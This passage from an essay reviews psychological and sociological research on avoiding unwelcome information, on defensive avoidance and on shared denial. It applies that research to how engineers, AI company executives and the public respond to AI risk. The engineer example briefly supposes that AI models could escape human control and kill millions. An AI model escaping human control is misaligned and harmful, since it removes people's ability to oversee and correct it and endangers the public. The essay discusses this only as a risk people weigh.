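Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, got the same result in a double-blind version. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) is a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in variations of the game. When they could choose, 40% of participants avoided the information, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when people received it automatically.

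People might skip the button because they want an excuse, or because they are in a hurry and don't read the screen carefully. Vu and colleagues separate these explanations by comparing people who clicked with people who received the information automatically. Those who clicked were more generous. If inattention were the only reason for skipping, they would have been an ordinary sample of participants, and the two groups would have been equally generous. Vu and Molho, in *Reluctant altruism*, conclude that inattention cannot be the only cause, that people who want to do right look for the information, and that ignorance has value for people who need an excuse.

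That conclusion is correct but incomplete, because similar results can arise without anyone seeking an excuse. For example, a group of 100 players might include 50 who would give up the dollar if they knew that interests conflicted, so 50% would choose generously if everyone were informed. Of the 50 selfish players, 25 don't click, because nothing they could learn would change their choice. Of the 50 generous players, 15 misunderstand the button and take the $6. As a result, 40 players stay ignorant and the share of generous choices falls by 15 points, to 35%. Among the 60 who clicked, 35 choose generously, which is 58%. These figures are close to those in the meta-analysis.

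Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, found a better way to measure excuse-seeking. They changed only one thing about the game, which was to send the chooser's payment to a third person. The chooser then had nothing selfish to excuse, and anyone who wished to look fair could click and act fairly without giving up any money. Many still did not click. Across four studies with 4,626 participants, Exley and Kessler attribute at most 19 to 34% of the avoidance in the ordinary game to people's concern for their image, including their self-image. The rest could come from laziness, inattention, confusion, reluctance to trade one person's interests against another's, or not wanting to learn that the best outcome was out of reach. In additional treatments, they found no sign that redirecting the payment affected avoidance in itself, for example by making people pay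 less attention.

If that share also held in the meta-analysis, where 40% of participants avoided the information, about 8 to 14 in every 100 participants would be avoiding it to have an excuse. This estimate is rough because it combines different samples.

Small changes to the game greatly affect how many players stay ignorant. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) compares 14 published studies and finds rates from 16 to 73%. Ignorance is less common when information is cheaper or fairness costs less, and more common under time pressure. In one of Grossman's own experiments, it fell sharply when players had to choose actively between knowing and not knowing, and fell further when they saw the payments unless they asked not to. Laziness would explain that result, but so would wanting an excuse, because "I didn't click" is a better excuse than "I asked not to know".

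Evidence from outside the game suggests that excuses are at least part of the explanation. Vu and Molho describe an experiment in which a player who had to divide $10 with a stranger could instead leave with $9, and the stranger would never learn of the game. Four in ten paid the dollar to leave, but almost nobody did when the stranger would not know about the game in any case. In another study, people recycled fewer bottles at a machine that offered to donate their deposit to charity, apparently because they didn't want to be asked. And in an experiment with 7,978 people in 20 countries, those more prone to guilt gave more in every condition, but their giving also fell further when they could avoid the information, perhaps because they had more guilt to avoid.

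### When not knowing helps

Deliberate ignorance is the wider category, covering any conscious choice, whatever the motive, not to know something one could easily find out. *Homo Ignorans* (2016), by the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel, argues that people use it for sensible purposes, such as sparing themselves useless pain, preserving a surprise, staying impartial or strengthening their position in a negotiation. Hertwig also co-wrote the medical meta-analysis, and the Max Planck Institute, in its account of the medical findings, likewise described avoidance as "not necessarily irrational".

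The textbook result leaves room for this, because it holds only if information has no effect on feelings and nobody else reacts to what a person knows. The first condition fails for the woman whose treatment would save only 10. The second fails when a robber threatens a bank clerk. A clerk who has never learned the combination of the safe cannot reveal it, and is safer if the robber knows this. Similarly, where insurers may ask for past genetic test results, someone who has never been tested has none to declare.

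Information can also hurt people who can neither use it well nor ignore it. An examiner who knows which pupil wrote an essay can't simply decide not to be influenced, so schools hide the names. Similarly, Sicherman and colleagues cite research showing that small investors tend to sell after a drop in prices and then fail to buy back in before prices recover. Investors who don't check their accounts during a fall can't sell at the bottom. In the same Vanguard data, ostrich-like investors traded less in falling markets, but Sicherman and colleagues couldn't see whether a trade was a purchase or a sale, so they couldn't show that looking away had made anyone richer.

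People sometimes even avoid information in order to stay generous. Grossman and Hua point to studies in which some participants avoided learning what a kind choice would cost them, so that they would not be tempted to abandon it. Such cases are rare and tend to disappear after small changes to the experiment.

These defenses apply to people who bear the consequences themselves or whose ignorance makes their judgment fairer. They are much weaker for a surgeon who would rather not know his complication rate, or for the chooser who doesn't click, because other people bear the consequences of their ignorance.

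### From personal news to a shared threat

Let the 10% in the dread example now be somebody's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in their lifetime. The woman could gain 50 from treatment because the treatment was hers to take. Since one ordinary citizen can do so little about a catastrophe, learning more is worth close to 0 to them in better decisions, and a small amount of dread outweighs it. By this reasoning people should avoid news about shared dangers more readily than they avoid medical tests. (Attention is also costly quite apart from dread, which would push the same way.)

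However, no test can tell people whether an AI catastrophe will happen. An article might be equally likely to move a reader's estimate of the risk from 10% to 5% or to 15%. If the reader's dread is 0.4 at 5% and 1.8 at 15%, reading the article raises it by only 0.1 on average, compared with 2 for the medical test. So fear of what one might find out, which explains a good deal of avoidance in medicine, is a weak reason to skip articles about AI.

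The evidence on attention utility probably carries over better. Many people who worry about AI already know roughly what the articles contain, as the investors knew about their losses, and dwelling on it is what hurts. A patient who gets a negative result can stop thinking about the disease, but reading an article about AI brings no such relief, and the subject remains just as unpleasant.

Even so, the measured effects are too small to explain much of the public's inaction by themselves. Logins at Vanguard fell by about a tenth after a bad day, so most of those who would have looked still did. If people skipped one AI story in ten out of dread, they would still be well informed. The meerkat results and the login figures from the 2008 crash also suggest that very alarming news can attract people's attention.

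Avoiding a threat also involves other people more when the threat is shared. An investor can ignore a portfolio without anybody noticing, whereas AI comes up at work and over dinner. The philosopher Kai Spiekermann's *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* argues that people can maintain a biased belief much more easily when all their peers share it.

Excuses should matter more for people who contribute to a threat than for those who don't. Vu and colleagues note that citizens are often reluctant to engage with information about climate change, and many citizens contribute a little to climate change through what they burn and buy. Hardly anyone contributes to the danger from AI in a way that learning more could make them feel guilty about. The people most like the chooser in the laboratory work at AI companies. An executive who never orders a test for dangerous abilities in a new model has no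 results to disclose and no awkward reason to delay the launch.

In a company without testing rules, ignorance is the default, since nobody learns what a model can do until someone pays for the tests. A legal duty to test would make knowing the default, and in the laboratory experiments the fewest players stayed ignorant under that condition. The duty would help whether the executive wanted an excuse or was simply busy. Accusing executives of not caring may work less well. Linh Vu, who led the meta-analysis, has suggested that moralistic framing threatens people's self-image and so encourages willful ignorance, though Vu adds that researchers still need to test this properly.

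In the game, a chooser who didn't click lost nothing, and only the recipient could suffer. But an executive who declines to test a dangerous model could die in the same catastrophe as everyone else, which gives them a selfish reason to run the test.

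## Defensive avoidance when no way out is in sight

An investor who doesn't check her account is avoiding information. People can also take in all the information, believe it, and avoid only the decision it requires. The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann called this defensive avoidance in *Decision Making* (1977). They thought it sets in when every option looks bad to a person and they no longer expect to find a better one.

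### Four questions and five patterns

Janis and Mann drew on research on how people respond to warnings of air raids, floods, tornadoes and severe illness. In their theory, as summarized in *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress* (Tait, 1986), a decision is stressful when a person wants both to accept and to reject the same course of action. The stress grows with the number and importance of the goals they expect to sacrifice. After a warning, it also grows with their commitment to what they are already doing.

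The person then asks four questions in turn:

1. Are the risks serious if I don't change?
2. Are the risks serious if I do change?
3. Is it realistic to hope for a better solution?
4. Is there enough time to look for it and think it over?

A "maybe" counts as a yes. The first clear "no" ends the sequence and determines how the person copes. Suppose an engineer who trains models at an AI company has just become convinced that such models could escape human control and kill millions of people.

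| First "no" | Pattern | What the engineer does |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | Unconflicted adherence (carrying on) | Keeps training models, untroubled, because she thinks her own work adds nothing to the danger |
| Question 2 | Unconflicted change | Accepts a friend's offer of a job in hospital software without considering anything else |
| Question 3 | Defensive avoidance | Stays, and avoids the question of whether she should |
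| Question 4 | Hypervigilance (panic-like search) | Resigns overnight with no plan, because that was the first escape she thought of |
| None | Vigilance (careful search) | Compares several courses of action and then chooses |

Even if she accepts the threat, the first question stays open, since she might think the company would train the same models without her. If she does think staying is dangerous, the second question is what she would lose by leaving: her salary, her shares and whatever influence she has over the project. Someone without a family to support, or with another job offer, might find leaving easy.

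For the third question, she needs only to suspect that there might be a better option than staying or resigning. She might move to the team that tests models for dangerous abilities, or persuade colleagues to refuse to work on a launch until outsiders have tested the model. How much time she has to search depends on her forecast, and an engineer who expects disaster next month will search very differently from one who expects it in ten years.

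Janis and Mann regarded only the last pattern as sound. Vigilant people consider many options, weigh the possible drawbacks of each, look for new information and accept it even when it is unwelcome, reconsider options they had ruled out, and plan for what could go wrong. Janis and Mann judged a decision by how it was made, so the engineer who takes the hospital job has decided badly even if leaving was right.

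### Delay, delegation and rationalization

If the engineer loses hope of a better option, Janis and Mann expect her to avoid facing the problem in one of three ways. She can delay, telling herself she will decide after the next launch. She can shift responsibility, reasoning that the company pays a safety team to worry about this and that the government would surely step in. Or she can rationalize, which they called bolstering, by exaggerating the advantages of staying and playing down the drawbacks. For example, she might tell herself that the models may cure diseases and that a replacement might be less careful than she is.

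Some of these thoughts may be true. They count as bolstering only if she gives them more weight than she would have with a good alternative in view, and an observer can rarely know that. Janis and Mann's examples have the same weakness. They include the Nixon administration, which ignored warnings of an energy crisis, and Admiral Kimmel, who commanded the American fleet at Pearl Harbor. Anyone who knows how these cases ended will find it easy to see avoidance in them.

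The Melbourne Decision Making Questionnaire, which Mann and others published in 1997, measures avoidance more directly. People mark each of its 22 statements as not true for them (0), sometimes true (1) or true (2), according to *Validation and invariance across age and gender for the Melbourne Decision-Making Questionnaire* (Filipe, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020). Six statements cover shifting responsibility, or "buck-passing", such as "I do not like to take responsibility for making decisions", so buck-passing scores run from 0 to 12. Five cover procrastination, and the other eleven cover vigilance and hypervigilance.

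The questionnaire does not measure rationalizing. An earlier version did, with statements such as "I only want to hear information about my preferred alternative", according to UBC Sauder's *Flinders Decision Making Questionnaire (DMQ)*, a reference page from a Canadian business school. Few people would admit to this, and those who rationalize successfully would not notice it. Yet rationalizing may be the most important of the three forms of defensive avoidance for a threat like AI, where there are many arguments on both sides and they are hard to check.

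The scoring also fits the theory poorly. One item, on feeling pessimistic about finding a good solution, almost exactly matches Janis and Mann's condition for defensive avoidance, but UBC Sauder's *Melbourne Decision Making Questionnaire* lists it under hypervigilance. Filipe and colleagues report that Mann and his co-authors thought buck-passing and procrastination could also indicate unconflicted adherence. If so, a high score on those scales cannot distinguish a frightened person from one who sees no serious risk.

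The questionnaire also asks what people usually do, not how they handle a particular decision. Researchers often treat the answers as personality traits, as in *Commonalities and differences in trait-like, risky, and utilitarian decision-making styles*, a 2026 study of people recovering from heroin dependence. The procrastination scores are fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.69 between tests a month apart, according to *A vignette study of option refusal and decision deferral*. Janis and Mann's theory, however, concerns how the same person can search carefully for a house but avoid thinking about a tumour. A habitual procrastinator may well put off thinking about AI for reasons unrelated to losing hope.

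### Controlling the danger or the fear

Public health messages meant to frighten people into protecting themselves sometimes worked and sometimes backfired. In *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why. The model builds on the psychologist Howard Leventhal's earlier distinction between controlling a danger and controlling one's fear of it.

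The fuller account in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) divides threat into severity (how bad the harm would be) and susceptibility (how likely one is to suffer it). It divides efficacy into response efficacy (the belief that the recommended response works) and self-efficacy (the belief that one can carry it out). A smoker may be sure that quitting prevents cancer but also be sure that he could never quit.

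People judge the threat first. If it seems trivial or remote, they do nothing and never consider efficacy. In 1988, American officials advised some 80 million households to test for radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into homes and causes lung cancer. The test was cheap and simple, but few people did it, mostly because they assumed their own homes had less radon than average.

When a threat seems high, people's response depends on perceived efficacy, meaning whether they think they can protect themselves. Those who think they can will control the danger, for example by wearing sunscreen to prevent skin cancer. Those who think they can't will control their fear instead, by not thinking about skin cancer, dismissing the warning as overblown, or resenting whoever is trying to frighten them. (Witte uses "defensive avoidance" only for not thinking about the threat, a narrower meaning than Janis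 and Mann's.) In her model, people switch from controlling the danger to controlling their fear at a critical point, where perceived threat begins to exceed perceived efficacy.

Suppose a colleague now asks the engineer to sign a letter demanding that outside experts test the next model before release. She rates the threat 7 out of 7 for severity and 4 for likelihood, a total of 11. She rates the letter's chance of working at 5 but her own ability to sign it at only 2, because she expects the company to fire her. Her efficacy total is 7, four points below the threat, so Witte's model predicts that she will leave the message unanswered and try to forget it.

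A lawyer then convinces her that the law protects people who sign. Her second rating rises from 2 to 7, which brings her efficacy to 12, one point above the threat, so we would expect her to sign. But if a forecast she reads that evening raises her estimate of the likelihood from 4 to 6, the threat reaches 13 and we would expect her to avoid the subject again, even though she is just as able to sign and has more reason to.

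This arithmetic follows Witte's worked examples, which subtract one total from the other. The subtraction is the least convincing part of the theory, because there is no common unit for how terrible a catastrophe would be and how well a letter would work. It also leaves out the first stage of the model, so a person who finds the threat trivial and the response easy gets a positive score, as though they were controlling the danger.

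In her studies, Witte standardized the answers, so a score of zero meant that a person's efficacy and threat were equally far from the group average. Roughly half of any group will therefore score below zero, even if everyone in it feels able to cope. In her first pilot study, 40 students read a message about AIDS; 20 scored above zero and 19 below. Those above zero had more favourable attitudes to condoms. They also reported somewhat stronger intentions to use them, but that difference could easily have been chance. Witte presented these results as preliminary.

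Other studies support the importance of efficacy, but they don't test whether frightening messages make people without it turn away. That is a question for the meta-analyses of such messages. Roberto, Zhou and Lu (2021), in *The Effects of Perceived Threat and Efficacy*, surveyed 164 students twice during the COVID-19 pandemic about social distancing, and all their predictions about controlling the danger held. In *Coping with stressful decisions*, people described a romantic decision and a school decision they were facing, and reported three weeks later how they had handled them. Their confidence in their own abilities influenced how they coped.

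### Where the two models disagree

Both models predict that the engineer will turn to avoidance if she thinks the danger is great and that nothing she could do would help. Their predictions differ if she thinks the letter is useless but suspects that somebody could find a better response. Janis and Mann would expect her to look for it if she has time. Witte's model concerns a response that somebody has recommended, so it predicts that she will manage her fear. The difference is large for AI because nobody can offer the public a proven response comparable to using a condom or testing for radon, but many people may still hope that one exists.

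Anger is also difficult to classify. Witte's examples of people controlling their fear include residents who angrily protest against a nearby nuclear reactor. Counting anger as fear control makes sense for sunscreen, because anger at a health official doesn't protect anyone's skin. But protest may be the only way residents can get a reactor closed or made safer. By the same rule, the engineer would be avoiding the danger if she marched outside her own company's offices. A researcher who applied Witte's categories to AI unchanged would therefore count some of the most active people as avoiders. It would be better to ask what the protesters expect to achieve.

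### Whether people ask the questions in order

Nobody seems to have shown that people go through Janis and Mann's sequence of questions. Lindell and Perry (2012), in *The Protective Action Decision Model*, point out that people have to receive a warning, pay attention to it and understand it before they can do anything else with it. People who avoid information about AI may therefore never reach the first question.

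The later answers can also change the earlier ones. When the engineer decides that no better option exists and begins to rationalize, she revises her answer to question one, and the risk of staying comes to seem smaller. If she succeeds, she will sincerely say that the risk is not serious, and her stress will fade. A psychologist who meets her a month later will classify her as showing unconflicted adherence, as if she had never been worried. Witte's model has the same loop, since people who control their fear by playing down the threat end up with a low estimate of it.

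Few studies have tested the sequence. Tait describes one by Perry, Lindell and Green, who interviewed 230 people living at three distances from Mount St. Helens while the volcano threatened to erupt. They expected those nearest to feel most at risk and to cope differently. But the three groups felt equally at risk, so the study could not compare how people cope at different levels of perceived risk.

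Tait's own survey covered executives at 263 manufacturing companies who had decided or were deciding where to open or expand a plant. Janis and Mann predict that people search best under moderate stress, since calm people have no reason to search and overwhelmed people can't. Only one of Tait's four measures, the number of sites considered, followed that pattern, and only weakly. Executives under greater stress did more to estimate risks and re-examine rejected sites. But choosing a factory site is not very frightening, so perhaps none of the executives reached the level of stress at which the theory predicts trouble. Tait also dropped from her stress scale the question about how confident they had been of finding an optimal solution. Her survey therefore provides little evidence about the loss of hope that is supposed to cause defensive avoidance.

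*Coping with serious threat*, an experiment at Yale University, came closer to the case of AI. Participants watched a film about the threat of nuclear war, then half received a message meant to give them hope of averting one and the others received a neutral message. The researchers planned to see whether those given the hopeful message avoided the subject less, but they found no sign that it had made anyone more hopeful, so the experiment couldn't test the theory. One failed message is weak evidence, but it suggests that giving people hope about a danger on that scale may be hard.

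### Recognizing avoidance without looking at the outcome

Tait's strongest objection is that the four faulty patterns are nearly impossible to tell apart. Janis and Mann defined each pattern by which of seven criteria for good decision making the person fails to meet, and defensive avoidance differs from unconflicted adherence on only one of them. Someone who is hopeless about AI and someone who has never worried about it will both go to work, read little about the subject and make no plans. A University of Pittsburgh lecture on Witte's model makes a similar point about health campaigns, where frightened and indifferent audiences can both appear not to respond.

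This makes a circular explanation tempting. An observer sees that the engineer has done nothing, concludes that she must have lost hope, and then explains her inaction by the lost hope. To avoid the circle, a researcher has to find out what she believes about the risk, the options and the time available before she decides, and see whether those beliefs predict what she does.

Asking people directly whether they are avoiding a threat doesn't help much because, as Witte conceded, those who are avoiding it won't know it. She asked students whether a message had made them want to think about AIDS, then checked their answers against a memory test and a thought-listing task. Beliefs about hope and efficacy are easier to report because people have less reason to hide them. A worried person who says "nothing I could do would make any difference" gives an interviewer the most important information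 for applying either theory.

### When there really is no good option

Both theories depend on what people believe about their options, whether or not the belief is correct. Suppose the engineer spends a year talking to colleagues, lawyers and regulators, considers every option anyone suggests, and concludes that none would help. She has searched as carefully as Janis and Mann could ask, yet she now answers "no" to question three, which in their model leads to defensive avoidance. Their model has no pattern for a person who searches carefully, finds only bad options and calmly takes the least bad one.

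Putting off her resignation, leaving the matter to the regulator and getting on with her work can be reasonable, though they might look like avoidance too. Delay does no harm if no action would help, and leaving a decision to others is sensible if they know more or have more power. Most people leave the safety of bridges to engineers without anyone calling it buck-passing. Rationalizing is different because it distorts her beliefs. If she admits that the danger is real and that she can't reduce it, she will notice if a real option turns up next year, but she probably won't if she has persuaded herself that the danger is small.

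Witte advises talking about what works when an audience is already controlling its fear, and people do seem to want that information. After the Chernobyl disaster, European authorities tried to reassure the public that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear power stations, which Witte cites, 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident and 40% wanted to know about measures to protect the public. But in her model perceived efficacy moves people to act, and a campaigner can raise it with a false promise. Telling worried people that they can prevent a catastrophe by cancelling a chatbot subscription might well turn their fear into action, but it would not reduce the danger.

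Most people who worry about AI have far less influence than the engineer. Neither theory distinguishes believing that one citizen can't change the outcome from believing that a million couldn't, because Janis, Mann and Witte were all thinking of a person deciding for themselves. A citizen with no hope of changing the outcome alone might still answer "maybe" to question three if she thought enough others would join her, so her estimate of what others are prepared to do may matter as much as her estimate of the danger.

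## Denial as a shared social practice

People usually find out whether enough others would act on a threat by talking to them. In the winter of 2000 to 2001, people in one Norwegian town hardly talked about global warming, although most of them knew about it and found it troubling. The sociologist Kari Norgaard lived among them and described them in *We Don't Really Want to Know* (2006) and the book *Living in Denial* (2011).

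### A winter without snow

Norgaard gave the town, which had about 14,000 inhabitants, the pseudonym Bygdaby. She chose Norway because the usual explanations for ignoring global warming, that people lack facts, money or an interest in politics, apply least there. Norwegians were rich, well educated and politically active, and they tied with the Japanese for the highest newspaper readership in the world.

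She went to meetings, read the papers, watched the regional news and noted which subjects never came up. She also interviewed 21 women and 25 men for one to two hours each. They ranged from students to retired shopkeepers and from Communists to members of the Christian People's Party. She first asked what challenges faced the town, the country and the world. Many did not mention global warming, so she asked about the weather, and then whether they thought the climate was changing, whether they discussed it with friends and what Norwegians ought to do.

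People in the town had plenty of unusual weather to discuss. October was four degrees Celsius warmer than the 30-year average, and November was five degrees warmer. The snow arrived in late January, two months late. The ski resort opened on 26 December with a single run of artificial snow between bare slopes, after its owner spent 17 million kroner (about $1.8 million) on snow-making equipment. A taxi driver told Norgaard that a shorter season hurt everybody in town. Ice fishers used to come to the lake by train from eastern Norway, but the ice was thin that winter, and a woman who walked on it fell through and drowned. Between November and January, the country's three largest newspapers ran 34 stories on climate change.

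When neighbours chatted about the odd weather, they often shook their heads and mentioned climate change. Norgaard met one person who said he was not concerned and a couple who raised doubts, but nobody who dismissed the issue as insignificant. Lars, a local politician, did not know whether pollution was to blame but thought it wrong to take the chance.

Beyond these remarks, Norgaard never heard the subject discussed at the strategy meetings she attended, even those of environmental groups, and she found no discussion of it in the local newspaper. The climate researcher Mike Hulme, however, writes in *My 2011 'Climate Book of the Year'* (2026) that local papers did link the warm winter to global warming, but that residents still wrote no letters to the editor, put no pressure on politicians and burned as much fuel as before.

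Kjersti, who taught at the agricultural school, told Norgaard, "We live in one way and we think in another." Norgaard calls this a double reality, a phrase she adapted from the psychiatrist Robert Lifton, who had written about people living with nuclear weapons. They know they could all die at any moment but keep to their routines as if they didn't know, which in Cohen's terms is implicatory denial.

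### Keeping the subject out

Norgaard's companion paper, *People want to protect themselves a little bit* (2006), explains why residents preferred not to think about climate change. Thinking about it made them afraid for their security, and it made them feel helpless and guilty, which threatened their idea of themselves as good people. Vigdis, a student who worked against racism, said she often got afraid when she sat down and thought about climate change, but that it did not enter her everyday life. Another resident held his hands in front of his eyes and said people "want to protect themselves a bit".

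The residents resemble the investors who do not log in after a bad day, but Norgaard adds that a community can make the avoidance easy. Bygdaby valued optimism, self-control and being "cool". Someone who brought up the melting ice over dinner would be admitting fear in front of people who prized composure, and raising a question that nobody at the table could answer. A review for the Society of Environmental Journalists lists other items in the residents' "tool kit", including recycling faithfully, attending to errands and bills, and thinking that at least they were not as bad as the Americans.

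Local habits of attention also kept global warming out of conversation. Residents found it more normal to think about what had happened in the town 200 years ago than about what might happen in 20 years. Monuments marked the town's conversion to Christianity and the place where Russian soldiers had camped in the Second World War. People kept up the dialect, the traditional food and the costumes, and joked that they had eyes on the back of their heads. They followed events in northern Norway more closely than events in Rome, which is about as far away. A resident called Soren compared this to pulling a *nisselue*, a traditional hat, down over one's shoulders. Global warming mostly concerns the future and distant places, so it fitted badly into such conversations.

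Norgaard took the idea of norms of attention from the sociologist Eviatar Zerubavel. In *Climate Change in the Age of Numbing*, Norgaard summarizes his view that people learn from those around them what to ignore, and only later come to see it as naturally irrelevant. If so, they can ignore something without feeling that they are avoiding it.

Residents' habits of attention are weaker evidence of denial than their feelings. A town that had never heard of global warming might have the same monuments and read the same local paper. Norgaard suggests that some residents, especially older ones, turned further towards the past as the future grew more worrying, and notes that many of the "traditional" costumes and cobbled streets were recent. But a love of local history explains only why the climate was hard to think about, while the man with his hands over his eyes was describing something he preferred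 not to see.

### Stories of innocence

When the subject did come up, residents told stories that made it easier to bear. They said that Norwegians were simple people, close to nature, and that Norway was a little country that had been poor until recently. They also said that the Americans were the real culprits, since they produced a quarter of the world's greenhouse gases but made up only 4% of its population, a figure that the national papers often repeated.

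These stories were true but selective. Norway emitted 42.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2001, or over nine tonnes for each of its roughly 4.5 million people. That was about half the American figure but more than twice the world average. It excludes emissions from the oil and gas that Norway exported, and Norway had tripled its production of both in ten years.

The government told its own stories, which Norgaard calls claims to virtue, borrowing Lifton's phrase for the way Nazi doctors described their killings as a means of preventing disease. Ministers and companies argued that new Norwegian gas plants would help the climate because gas is cleaner than coal, and that the country should pump more oil because its oil caused fewer emissions than other countries' oil. Norway had promised under the Kyoto Protocol to keep its emissions no more than 1% above their 1990 level, but by 2001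 they had risen by 20%.

Norgaard treats these arguments as excuses. They suited the people who made them, but that does not make them wrong. Gas emits much less than coal, and whether exporting it lowers the world's emissions depends on whether buyers burn it instead of coal or in addition to it.

Norgaard argues more broadly that the silence served an economic interest. Norwegians owed much of their wealth to oil, and by not talking seriously about the climate, the people of Bygdaby helped make this reliance on oil seem normal, without anyone having to plan it. She borrows the political theorist Steven Lukes's idea that power works most insidiously when it keeps people from forming a grievance at all.

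The claim that oil explains the silence is the least well supported part of the account. Bygdaby lost money in warm winters, so its residents had a local economic reason to speak up as well as a national one to keep quiet. If the claim is right, people in towns that gain little from fossil fuels should talk more about climate change, but a study of one town cannot test that.

### Why silence feeds on itself

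In *The Elephant in the Room* (2006), Zerubavel argues that silence of this kind is a joint effort. Anyone can end it by mentioning the subject, so everyone has to cooperate. The pressure to cooperate grows as more people join in. Someone who breaks a silence at a party contradicts the whole room rather than one friend, and finds fewer people who will confirm having noticed anything. The pressure also grows with time, because anyone who speaks up after ten years must explain why they did not do so earlier. Eventually people avoid mentioning the silence as well as the subject.

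Part of this is inference. Suppose a newcomer to a town thinks it as likely as not that something is wrong with the winters, and assumes that residents who had noticed a problem would mention it at dinner one time in five. One silent guest tells her very little. Ten silent guests lower her estimate from a half to about a tenth, if each decides independently whether to speak. If they are quiet because the others are quiet, however, ten silences may be worth no more than one, and she will leave much too reassured. (How badly people misjudge each other's views on AI is a question for polls.)

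A single remark can matter for the same reason. Once one person has spoken, the next person to speak contradicts a smaller group and has someone who can back them up.

### When denial spreads and when it limits itself

Denial can also spread without embarrassment or mistaken inference. Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) models people who share a stake in a project and see the same public news, so nobody learns anything from the others' actions. After bad news, each person can accept it and stop, or explain it away and carry on. Explaining it away lets them feel hopeful for a while but leads to a bad decision.

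In the model, a person's final outcome is θ[α*e* + (1 − α)*e′*], where *e* is 1 if she carries on and 0 if she stops, and *e′* is the average of the others' choices. The value of carrying on, θ, is higher after good news than after bad, and α is the share of her outcome that depends on her own choice. Before the outcome arrives, she also feels hope or dread equal to *s* times the outcome she expects.

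Suppose two executives run rival AI companies and each must decide whether to launch a powerful new model. Let α be a half, so each bears half the effect of her own launch and half the effect of her rival's. A launch is worth 1 if the technology is sound and −1 if it is dangerous. Launching costs 0.3, and *s* is 0.7. Both executives were 90% sure that the technology was sound until they read a test report showing that it is dangerous. An executive who explains the report away goes back to being 90% sure.

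| Her response to the report | Rival faces it and cancels | Rival explains it away and launches |
|---|---|---|
| Faces it and cancels | 0 | −0.85 |
| Explains it away and launches | −0.205 | −0.74 |

If both face the report, neither launches and neither loses anything. If only the rival launches, the realist loses 0.5 from the damage and 0.35 (0.7 × 0.5) from dreading it beforehand, for a total payoff of −0.85.

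If both explain it away, she loses 0.3 on her launch and 1 to damage, a total of 1.3. Meanwhile she expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8, and that hope is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so her net payoff is −0.74. If she alone explains it away, she loses 0.8 and her hope is worth 0.595, so her net payoff is −0.205.

So each executive does best to copy the other. With a realistic rival she should face the report, even if denial could convince her completely, since denial would still leave her at −0.1. With a rival in denial she should join in, because his launch will do the damage anyway and denial at least spares her the dread. Two realists are safe, while two deniers each end up at −0.74, but neither denier gains by facing the truth first.

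The result depends on how much hope and dread matter. With these numbers, both executives face the report if *s* is below about 0.62, and both explain it away if *s* is above 0.8. Between those values, either pattern can last. Bénabou shows that such a range exists whenever (1 − *q*)(θ<sub>H</sub> − θ<sub>L</sub>) < (1 − α)(−θ<sub>L</sub>), where *q* is the prior chance of good news and θ<sub>H</sub> and θ<sub>L</sub> are the values of carrying on after good and bad news. The right-hand side is the harm that other people's denial does to each person. In the example, the left-hand side is 0.2 and the right-hand side is 0.5.

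When one person's denial helps other people, it makes them less likely to deny the truth themselves. Suppose a launch after the bad report would still bring a small benefit of 0.2, though less than it costs. An executive now gains 0.44 by explaining the report away if her rival accepts it, but only 0.37 if he explains it away too. His optimism benefits her, so the truth is less unpleasant and she has less reason to avoid it. Bénabou's examples include team sports and political campaigns, where one member's unrealistic confidence helps everyone else.

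Very bad news can also stop denial from spreading. If each dangerous launch did 2 units of damage instead of 1, an executive whose rival was in denial would face the report, because her payoff would be −1.7 if she faced it and −1.81 if she joined him. But Bénabou finds that in groups whose members' fates are closely tied, worse news can drive realists into denial.

He expects collective denial mostly in ventures with new and complex technology, a good chance of profit and a small chance of disaster, especially where people cannot easily leave. He also mentions global warming, which nobody can escape. In companies, he expects employees to take their beliefs from their leaders, because managers' mistakes hurt staff far more than the reverse.

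The evidence is suggestive. Bénabou cites a study of the American housing bubble in which managers who packaged mortgages for sale were more likely than property lawyers to buy a house at the peak, and slower to sell when prices fell. The managers seem to have believed that prices would hold up. But each might have believed this even if their colleagues had not, and Bénabou acknowledges that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm or market.

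Bénabou's model also fits Bygdaby less well than it fits a bank. His deniers regain their optimism, whereas Norgaard's residents still believed the climate was changing and merely avoided dwelling on it. The model does explain how a community can be stuck in denial when everyone would be better off if they all faced the facts.

### Measuring everyday denial

Survey researchers have since tried to find out how common Bygdaby's habits are. In *Avoidance, rationalization, and denial*, Wullenkord and Reese (2021) built a questionnaire and tested it on 354 Germans and then on another 453. It covers five ways people protect themselves from the subject of climate change: rationalizing their own part in it, avoiding it, denying that it will be severe for them, denying that it will be severe for the world, and denying guilt.

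Most people scored fairly low on denial. In the second sample, they denied guilt most and global severity least. People with higher overall scores reported behaving in less environmentally friendly ways. The correlation was −0.36, which means the scores account for roughly an eighth of the variation in reported behaviour. Scores were hardly related to willingness to donate money.

Denial of guilt was also almost unrelated to behaviour. Wullenkord (2021), the doctoral thesis that contains the study, suggests that some people who deny guilt may already be doing all they can. The scale would then score their accurate answers as self-protection.

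Avoidance was more common among people with more climate anxiety, while most of the other strategies were less common among them. This fits Norgaard's view that residents kept away from the subject because it frightened them. But Wullenkord questioned people only once, so it is unclear whether the anxiety led to avoidance or something else caused both.

In *From denial of facts to rationalization and avoidance*, Wullenkord (2022) surveyed 1,007 Germans and found no distinct groups, such as people who accept the facts but avoid their implications. People differed in how much they denied, and those who showed more of one type of denial tended to show more of the others. This is a problem for the idea that everyday denial is a separate condition. Right-wing convictions were associated with every type, especially denial of the facts. Norgaard had suggested that, in the United States at least,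 implicatory denial belongs mainly to the political left. The German results don't support that, although people may give the same answer for different reasons, such as fear or a wish to protect a privilege.

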